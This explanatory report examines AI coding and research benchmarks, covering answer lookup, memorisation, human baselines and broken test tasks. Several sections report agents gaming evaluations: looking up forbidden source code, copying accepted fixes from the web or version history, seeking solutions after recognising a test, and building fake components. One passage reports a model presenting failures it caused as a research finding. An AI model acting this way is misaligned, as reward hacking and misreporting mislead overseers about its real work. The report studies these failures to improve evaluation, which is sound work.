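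CAISI used a language model to search its own logs in late 2025, so the search did not depend on a list of addresses. Five models had each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, and the search found two attempts, both by OpenAI's o3, in which the agent succeeded by reading a newer version of the code. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

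### ProgramBench with the internet switched on

Yang and colleagues ran ProgramBench with open internet access to test what agents would do if they could reach the original source code. The instructions still forbade agents to look for the source or to submit the original program in a wrapper. Nine LLM judges, three copies each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the commands from each attempt. An attempt was flagged if at least five judges voted to flag it.

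The panel flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. For the three stronger models, 79% to 95% of the violations involved looking up source code. GPT 5 mini averaged only 15 calls per task in the main test, so its low rate may reflect how little work it did rather than a stronger tendency to follow the rules.

The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the stronger models' tasks, mostly because the rule was unclear in places. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program used, from copies already on the machine. Five judges called this a violation, while the other four considered it legitimate because the libraries were written by people other than the program's developers. On another task, the same model read a project's public documentation online, which four judges called a violation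 and five considered legitimate.

The exact percentages therefore depend on what the designers count as a violation. But borderline cases don't account for the whole result. For Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest rate, the votes clustered at zero and nine, so every judge agreed on many of its violations.

### Bug fixes found online

The ProgramBench experiment measured how often agents looked for answers, but not how many points they gained. An audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured both for bug fixing. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes the results. ("Reward hacking" means earning a high score without doing the intended task.)

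An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, without seeing which had passed. In 57%, Opus 4.8 found the accepted fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's version history, which was still in the container. Among successful attempts, 63% used a retrieved fix.

Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

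The drop for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than one would expect from its rate of copying. It had passed about 637 tasks, around 401 of them with a retrieved fix, but it passed only about 103 fewer under the restrictions. If all of those losses were among the 401, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion. A leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) once the researchers blocked the site.

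Lookup can still change which model appears better. Jain gives these scores for SWE-bench Multilingual, a bug-fixing benchmark that covers several programming languages:

| Model and reasoning setting | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

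Of these five, Opus 4.6 comes last with open access and second with restricted access.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models look up answers far more often than older ones. The Claude results fit this conclusion, but the GPT models showed no similar rise. In a later study, Dan and colleagues left the network open on their revised version of SWE-bench Pro, and the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts. The prompts and containers differed from Jain's, and Cursor found that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts at reward hacking. The lookup rate therefore depends partly on how evaluators set up the test.

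### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises it is taking a test may guess that an answer exists somewhere. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a reported bug using the copy of the program installed in its container. That copy was newer than the bug report, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and began searching for the fix.

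Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports how often this recognition appeared in the logs. The benchmark's tasks are bug fixes and open-ended features in existing codebases. The team hand-picked examples, such as a mention of hidden tests, and gave them to an agent that checked attempts at 50 tasks.

| Model | Attempts with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% |
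| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49.0% |

These figures count only what models wrote, so they exclude any model that recognised the test without mentioning it. The checker also read the models' reasoning only where it was available, which could affect comparisons between companies.

Aware agents do not necessarily cheat. In the benchmark's first results, before Fable 5, fewer than 1% of attempts showed signs of reward hacking. But Ehrenberg found that aware agents tended to look for ways to obtain an existing solution. In response, the team limited internet access to a list of approved sites. By default, its leaderboard now covers only the 88 of 100 tasks on which no agent had successfully cheated.

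The same count would mean little for ProgramBench, because its instructions tell the agent that the task is a benchmark. It would be more useful to know whether the agent recognises the program and remembers its code.

### Testing for memorised code

An agent that mainly recites source files from memory should do worse when it has to use a different programming language. Yang and colleagues tested this by forbidding agents to use the original program's language. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, and barely changed for the remaining models.

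The GPT results are strong evidence that those models' scores did not come mainly from word-for-word recall. The Claude results are harder to interpret, because Opus may have lost the use of remembered code or may have had to work in a language less suited to the task. Language choice clearly matters for reasons other than memory. The share of attempts in Python rose from 36% to 51% under the new rule, and Yang and colleagues suggest that some models did better because the rule led them to use a language they handled well.

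In half of the attempts in the main test, agents had already chosen a different language from the original, so the rule often required no switch. An average over all attempts therefore understates the rule's effect on attempts where the agent had to switch.

A more basic limitation is that a model can remember how a program works without remembering its text. It might recall which algorithm a compression tool uses, or how the tool treats an empty file, and write that logic in any language, so changing the language cannot detect this kind of memory.

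Epoch AI screened the programs in MirrorCode for signs that models had memorised them, then compared the findings with the agents' results. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, and they failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorisation. Remembering some of a program's code was therefore not enough to rebuild it, and if the screen is reliable, agents could also rebuild programs they had not memorised.

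Epoch AI accepts that memory may still have contributed. A program could pass the screen even if the model remembered its general design. The memorised programs may also have been harder, in which case memory could have helped a great deal without producing a perfect copy. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar programs of similar difficulty would give a better estimate of memory's effect.

MirrorCode's leaderboard adds a version of the language test in which agents rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Models have seen much less Ada code, and an agent cannot paste remembered Go or C into an Ada program, so success in Ada is good evidence against verbatim copying. An agent that fails in Ada may have lacked code to copy, or it may be worse at writing Ada because models have had less practice with it.

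Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen codebases. The results of the screen make this plausible, but rebuilding programs whose code has never been public would test it more directly.

Contamination can also grow after a benchmark's release. PaperBench's papers appeared in 2024, so the training data of models trained since then probably includes them, and perhaps the authors' code as well. Turning off web browsing, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5, doesn't remove what a model has already memorised. Some of the rise in PaperBench scores during 2025 could therefore come from memorisation, though the published scores don't show how much. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, 2026) found that the risk of memorisation varies greatly between tasks and between models, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

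### Defences and what they cost

ProgramBench and MirrorCode both cut the agent off from the internet while it works. Yang and colleagues first tried allowing access and penalising misuse, but the more capable models kept finding workarounds that the instructions didn't cover.

Restricting what agents can look up or install makes the benchmarks less realistic, because programmers normally read documentation online and install libraries that other people have written. The median original program in ProgramBench depends on 10 such libraries, and agents in MirrorCode cannot use third-party libraries at all. An agent may have to write code that a programmer would normally take from a library, so its score could understate how useful it would be at work.

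Allowing access only to package registries, as Cursor did, restores some of that realism. But registries often hold the source code of the programs in the benchmark, and some ProgramBench agents obtained it that way. This compromise is safer when the original project isn't in a registry.

**Clean containers.** An agent without internet access may still find an answer on its own machine. In early versions of ProgramBench, the agent that compiled each program then deleted the source code, but it often missed leftover files that revealed how the program worked. *Maco-RL* (2026), a study of agent training, describes similar leaks in other tests. On FeatureBench, a model was supposed to write code but recovered it from a second copy of the source elsewhere in the container. Removing such files makes a test only a little less realistic, but designers have to know that the files exist.

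MirrorCode moves the agent's code to another container for grading. That container doesn't have the original program, so code that merely wraps the original would fail. ProgramBench guards against the same thing by deleting every exact copy of the original before grading.

Dan and colleagues found that some bug-fixing agents that could not download a missing component built a fake one outside their patch. The agents' work passed in their own container but failed in a clean one. Testing in a clean container does not reveal a fake component inside the patch, so the researchers also check the patches.

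Epoch AI tested MirrorCode's protections by telling agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. ProgramBench's defences have been less complete. According to Ehrenberg, its developers have described reward hacking even when the internet was blocked while agents worked.

**Held-out tests.** MirrorCode's hidden tests guard against hard-coded answers but not against copied source code, because a copy of the real program behaves correctly on any input. Even against hard-coded answers, held-out tests may help less than designers hope. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built to make cheating easy, found that they improved detection only slightly. An LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases, but the split votes on ProgramBench show that unclear cases are much harder to judge.

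**Private tasks.** Epoch AI keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private, including two of the 15 that count towards the leaderboard. This makes it harder for developers to train models on those tasks, deliberately or by accident. But two programs are too few for a precise comparison with the public ones, and outsiders cannot check private tasks for faults. Jain prefers tests built entirely from non-public code, because agents can then use the internet as they would in ordinary work.

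Better reporting would not make the tasks less realistic. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The 88-task leaderboard for Senior SWE-Bench comes close to doing this.

### Which benchmarks are more exposed

The best evidence that looking up answers during a run inflates scores comes from bug-fixing benchmarks with open internet access. Cursor ran the same models with and without access to the answers, and scores differed by up to 20.7 percentage points. The lookup rates for PaperBench (1.5%) and ProgramBench (up to 36%) were lower than the 57% for Opus 4.8, but they come from different models and detection methods, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks. ProgramBench would probably be very vulnerable with an open connection, because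 one download can supply the entire program. The main ProgramBench and MirrorCode results come from agents without internet access, so lookup is a smaller concern for those scores.

Memorisation is harder to rule out. Benchmarks based on famous open-source programs are probably more exposed to it than those based on recent papers, because a popular program's code has usually been public for years and exists in many copies. There is direct evidence for bug fixing, where OpenAI has reported leaked answers for SWE-bench Verified, but the experiments on ProgramBench and MirrorCode give only indirect evidence. The early ProgramBench results also limit how much memory can have helped, since none of the first nine models could completely rebuild any of the 200 programs, even though the code for all of them was public.

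## Comparison with human work

In early 2025, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning, and asked them to replicate some of the papers in the PaperBench benchmark. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

### PaperBench's human baseline

Starace and colleagues began the trial with four papers and three independent attempts at each. They matched participants to the papers those participants felt most confident about replicating. After a week, they graded the attempts and continued only the best one for each paper. Participants worked part-time and had four weeks in total. The human attempt at the fourth paper ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison excludes that paper.

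Participants and o1 got the same papers and addenda, similar instructions and the same blacklists, but other conditions differed:

| | Participants | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per paper | Three, with the best one counted | Three, averaged |
| Working time | 48 hours, spread over several weeks | 36 hours in one run |
| Help from AI assistants | Allowed | Not applicable |
| GPU | One A10, or a faster A100 in four attempts | One A10 |
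| Score on three papers | 41.4% | 26.6% |

Some of these differences favour the participants. A typical participant would have scored less than the best of three, and all participants could use tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The 41.4% is therefore a score for a strong researcher with the AI assistance of early 2025. The 48 hours also include time when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended, for example overnight, so participants worked fewer than 48 hours themselves.

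Starace and colleagues graded o1's work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. At first o1 was ahead, writing a lot of code quickly while the participants were perhaps still trying to understand the paper. But its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the participants overtook it after 24 hours, so a comparison that ended after a few hours would have put o1 above the PhDs. Starace and colleagues note that earlier tests of research engineering found the same pattern.

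The IterativeAgent scaffold kept o1 running, so early stopping doesn't explain the plateau. The model had another 35 hours but made little use of them. Starace and colleagues concluded that o1 could not work out how to improve what it had already written.

Three papers are a very small sample. They seem to have been of roughly average difficulty for o1, which averaged 26.0% on all 20 papers in its 36-hour runs. But o1's scores on individual papers typically differed from its average by about 11 points. If the gap between people and o1 varies as much from paper to paper, an average over three papers has a typical error of about 11 / √3, or 6 points. The measured gap is 14.8 points, so the participants were probably better than o1 on papers like these, but how much better is uncertain.

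Even the best participants earned well under half of the available credit. An agent could therefore have beaten them with a score of 50%.

The human baseline is also old, and participants today would have better AI assistants. A new baseline would have to specify which assistants they may use, because if a researcher hands the whole replication to an agent, the result no longer measures human ability separately. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40% on PaperBench-10 in November 2025, but this is hard to compare with the similar human score because the two come from different sets of papers and different working conditions.

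### Estimated time for an engineer

Paying experts to complete whole projects is expensive, so benchmark developers often estimate human effort instead. In MirrorCode's best-known comparison, Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, a toolkit that Claude Opus 4.7 copied almost perfectly in 14 hours.

At 40 hours a week, the range is 80 to 680 hours, so the upper end is more than eight times the lower. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code, so an engineer writing a copy of the same length would average 200 lines an hour at the fast end and 24 at the slow end. How long a particular engineer took would depend heavily on how well they knew this branch of biology and its file formats, and also on how long they spent removing small differences in output, since MirrorCode requires an exact match.

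Opus 4.7 was faster and cheaper than an engineer at both ends of the estimated range, though the size of its advantage is uncertain. It was about six times as fast as an engineer who needs 80 hours, and about 49 times as fast as one who needs 680. At $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assume for an expert, the engineer would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, compared with $251 for the agent.

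However, few engineers in 2026 would do this job without AI. The estimate indicates the project's size, but it doesn't show how much a company would gain by leaving an agent to work alone. To find that out, the company would have to compare the unattended agent with an engineer who also uses an agent. The PaperBench trial came closer to this comparison because its participants could use AI assistants.

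### Two research questions without known answers

In PaperBench and MirrorCode, agents redo work that somebody has already done successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents questions whose answers were not yet public, taking the central question from each of two papers that human teams had submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. The agent was not given the team's methods or findings, and the original authors reviewed the paper it produced.

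One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it can handle reliably. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for model use, a separate budget for GPUs and full access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

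The reviewers rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the personas paper got 2 (reject) and the paper on tables got 1 (strong reject). The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

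The engineering went much better, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing. People intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for clearer writing.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor research judgement. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas would work. Neither fundamentally changed direction afterwards, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

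The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. One of these reviewers, a subagent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents needed to redesign the research in response, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats.

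This resembles o1's plateau in PaperBench in early 2025, when o1 stopped improving its code after about an hour. The obstacle was different in 2026, because Opus 4.8 kept producing experiments that worked but were part of research plans it should have abandoned.

The human reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. AI reviewers made similar complaints, which makes it less likely that bias explains the rejections, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that these systems might have rejected any paper.

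A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same problems, so they can't be due to OpenClaw or Claude alone. But two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes three tests of models on work that Epoch AI's own staff do. In one, which was very similar to a whole-project benchmark, Claude Code had to rebuild a website that runs an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. It could use the academic paper, the live website and a description of the graphs.

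The copy was a working website, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original's, and it lacked the feature for comparing different settings. Anson Ho, the researcher who ran the test, judged it too inaccurate to use. He thought a person who knew the paper would need several days for the job, and he gave an agent a 10% chance of doing it on the first try by the end of 2026. He spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each test, so a more persistent user might have got a better copy.

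Epoch AI later expanded the tests and graded the results against the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

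A model that scores 65% may have saved less than 65% of the work, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, and the missing requirements may be the hardest ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these submissions if an employee had handed them in.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, much like the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

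Models fall short of full success partly because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. Before the October report, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always make models look noticeably less capable than an employee.

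In other tests of whole jobs, models also succeed partially far more often than completely. AA-Briefcase gives models projects based on thousands of emails, messages and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of requirements but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks.

The Remote Labor Index consists of complete freelance projects, including architecture, video and web applications. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Here too, the best model in July was Fable 5. Much of this work involves images, video or 3D design, so the low rate is weaker evidence about programming than the Epoch AI results are.

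### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. In November 2026 it published success rates for work completed without human intervention, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists as follows:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
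| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real requests, which makes them more relevant to AI research than invented tasks, but the sample can change because researchers choose what to delegate. If they learned between March and October which jobs agents do well, the success rate would have risen even without better models. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its figures. The human times are also estimates, so a job in the two-to-four-hour group might take a person longer.

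Success without help is a stricter standard than the one OpenAI used for some earlier figures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI adds that the September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The September and November figures are therefore not comparable enough to combine into one trend.

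OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not set a minimum success rate, so a system can meet it without doing such tasks reliably. In October, agents still failed to complete about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

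People also still supplied much of the research direction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled. But they said Codex had helped generate important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found may therefore be shrinking, at least when agents work with experienced researchers.

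### Rewriting large programs under supervision

The largest projects that engineers completed with agents in 2026 were rewrites of existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, more than 30 times as many as gotree. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

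GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. This took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer led most of the work with support from a team, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the same project would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Like the gotree figure, this is an estimate of human time from someone closely involved in the project.

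These projects are far larger than anything agents have completed in MirrorCode or ProgramBench, but the conditions were easier in two ways. First, an engineer could notice when an agent was going wrong and redirect it. Second, a rewrite starts from a program that already works, so developers can give the agent the old source code, which ProgramBench and MirrorCode withhold, and run the old and new versions on the same inputs to find differences.

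The rewrites are therefore good evidence that agents can do most of the programming on a very large project when an engineer directs them, but much weaker evidence that an agent could have finished either project alone.

### When the agent can check its work

Agents have done best when they could compare their work with a definite target, such as MirrorCode's visible tests or the old program in a rewrite. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no comparable target. They could check that their code ran, but they had no test for whether a hypothesis was worth another day of work or whether their data were too limited to support a conclusion.

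Feedback alone doesn't solve this problem, since AI reviewers gave those agents many accurate criticisms. A failed software test usually points to a specific difference that the agent can remove, but a reviewer's complaint that the data look hand-picked may require a new experiment. The agent first has to recognise that adding a caveat won't be enough.

A target also helps only if the agent uses it. In Epoch AI's February test, Claude Code had access to the original website, so it could in principle have entered the same settings in both versions and compared the predictions. Its copy still gave very different predictions. Agents in PRBench often failed in a similar way.

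OpenAI's results by type of task show that ease of checking does not fully explain how often agents succeed. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that required writing the code that runs finished models for users. Much of that code is fairly easy to check, because engineers can measure its speed and compare its output with that of an earlier version. The programming may be harder than the monitoring, or researchers may have given agents more ambitious programming tasks.

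Benchmark scores can also hide differences that matter at work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own tasks. The two models might look equally suitable to a company that saw only the index. A trial on a few of the company's own jobs, graded by the people who normally do them, would be a better guide.

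## How the difficulty compares with bug fixing

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had resolved 87.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In May, the same model resolved none of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. Part of the gap comes from the size of the tasks, but the two benchmarks also differ in how much effort agents put in, how strict the grading is and how sound the tasks are.

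### The same models on both kinds of benchmark

The table also includes SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI released as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | ProgramBench, resolved (May 2026) | ProgramBench, almost resolved (May 2026) | MirrorCode leaderboard |
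|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 87.6% | 64.3% | 0% | 3.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 80.8% | 53.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 80.6% | 54.2% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | – | 57.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 95.0% | 80.0% | – | – | – |

*Claude Opus 4.7 Just Dropped* and The Next Web (2026) list the bug-fixing scores for the first four models, which were released with the launch of Opus 4.7. R&D World (2026) took Fable 5's scores from the model's system card. The MirrorCode scores come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares the model with its rivals.

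AI companies choose their own scaffolds and settings when they report bug-fixing scores, while Yang and colleagues ran every model in the same minimal scaffold at its default settings. Epoch AI ran both SWE-bench Verified and MirrorCode itself, which removes some of this difference in setup. In its tests, Opus 4.7 scored 83% on SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 scored 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76%. The same models scored 40 to 67 points lower on MirrorCode.

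In the first MirrorCode results, from June 2026, no model had rebuilt any of the Large programs. For the strongest models, the gap on MirrorCode has since almost disappeared. Epoch AI gives each model three tries at each of 30 tasks, and the best score it lists is 98%, or about 88 exact copies in 90 attempts.

### Faults in the bug-fixing benchmarks

Some faults in SWE-bench Verified raise scores and others lower them, so a score of 87.6% may not mean that bug fixing is nearly solved. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%), which the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

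The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which only a particular implementation can pass. In one task, the issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The count_words test for the imaginary wordtop program has the same problem.

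Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behavior the issue doesn't describe. For example, the issue in one SymPy task describes a single missing root in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The original pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the full set. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so it must have passed at least 20 of them, and Fable 5, at 95.0%, at least 57.

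Some of these passes could be lucky guesses, but OpenAI also found signs that models remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework.

To check for memorisation more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced an original fix or the exact wording of some task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. All three models had therefore seen some of the tasks in training, but the experiment did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

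Anthropic also reports that its screens for memorisation flagged some SWE-bench problems. When it excluded them, Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6. This supports the comparison between the two models but gives little indication of how high either would score on unfamiliar bugs.

### SWE-bench Pro after its own audit

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know what the remaining failures meant.

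An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated these in the original codebases, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of all 731) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

Broken tasks can lower or raise a model's score. Strict tests and vague instructions cause correct work to fail, but tests that cover too little let incomplete work pass. The engineers named weak coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the agent-assisted review found. The audit therefore doesn't give a corrected score for any model.

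Some rankings have also dropped SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed it after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. The firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger changes, but has since dropped that too. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists FrontierCode-AA, Terminal-Bench and a test of questions about codebases. Scores from the revised version of SWE-bench Pro are not interchangeable with the older ones.

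Even after large corrections, bug-fixing scores would still be far higher than the first ProgramBench results. For example, Opus 4.8 still solved 73.0% of SWE-bench Pro when Cursor blocked most internet access. The faults matter more for comparisons with MirrorCode or with benchmarks that supply a full specification, because the gaps there are smaller.

### Project size

The average human fix in SWE-bench changes about 33 lines, while the more successful copies in ProgramBench had a median of 1,173 lines, about 36 times as many.

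A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent writes a program in 36 pieces, and each piece independently has an 87.6% chance of being right, the same as Opus 4.7's success rate on SWE-bench Verified. The chance that all 36 are right is

0.876³⁶ ≈ 0.9%

At that rate, an agent would complete fewer than two of ProgramBench's 200 programs, and a score of zero would not be surprising. An agent could therefore handle each small piece of a large project as well as it fixes bugs and still almost never finish the project.

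However, the calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. On MirrorCode, Opus 4.7 could run about two-thirds of the tests while it worked, so it could use failing tests to find and repair faulty pieces. Its 43% result shows that mistakes don't have to accumulate when an agent can find them.

DeepSWE falls between bug-fixing benchmarks and those that ask for whole projects. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 113 tasks in five languages, with solutions that need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. People wrote the tasks and tests for the benchmark instead of taking them from past pull requests. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list.

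The article also says that DeepSWE draws on private codebases, but its example comes from a public GitHub repository. An agent may therefore know the surrounding code, but it can't have memorized the solution, because nobody had already written the requested change.

The changes required in DeepSWE are five times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the extra length evidently does not make tasks much harder for every model. Opus 4.8 scored lower on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro (58% compared with 69.2%), while GPT-5.5 scored higher (70% compared with 58.6%). The two benchmarks used different scaffolds, and strict tests may have lowered GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro but not on DeepSWE.

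### Design choices and ProjDevBench

An agent that fixes a bug works within a design that other people have already tested. To measure how much that helps, researchers would need to compare completing a project with creating one under the same rules. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, with 15 tasks in which the agent receives a partial codebase and five in which it starts from nothing.

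The tasks come from a website that marks programming assignments for university students. Lu and colleagues began with about 2,800 problems, kept roughly 100 that involved a whole project, and chose 20 with clear specifications and thorough tests. Most require C++.

Agents submit their code to the website, which runs the tests and reports the kind of failure, such as a wrong answer or a program that took too long. Depending on the task, an agent may submit between two and 18 times, and its best submission counts. The final score is

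final = 0.8 × execution + 0.2 × code review

The execution score is the weighted share of tests passed. The code review combines automatic checks for broken rules, such as using forbidden libraries, with an LLM judge that also rates how readable and well organised the code is. On yes-or-no questions about the rules, the judge agreed with human reviewers 85.2% of the time.

Lu and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold, with one run per task. The table gives their execution scores for the two sets of tasks and their final scores for all 20.

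| Agent | Completing a codebase | Creating one | Drop in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Claude Code | 50.7 | 50.6 | 0 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Cursor | 72.9 | 71.5 | 1 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 in Cursor | 69.7 | 67.8 | 2 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 in GitHub Copilot | 59.8 | 55.2 | 5 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 79.2 | 69.2 | 10 | 77.9 |
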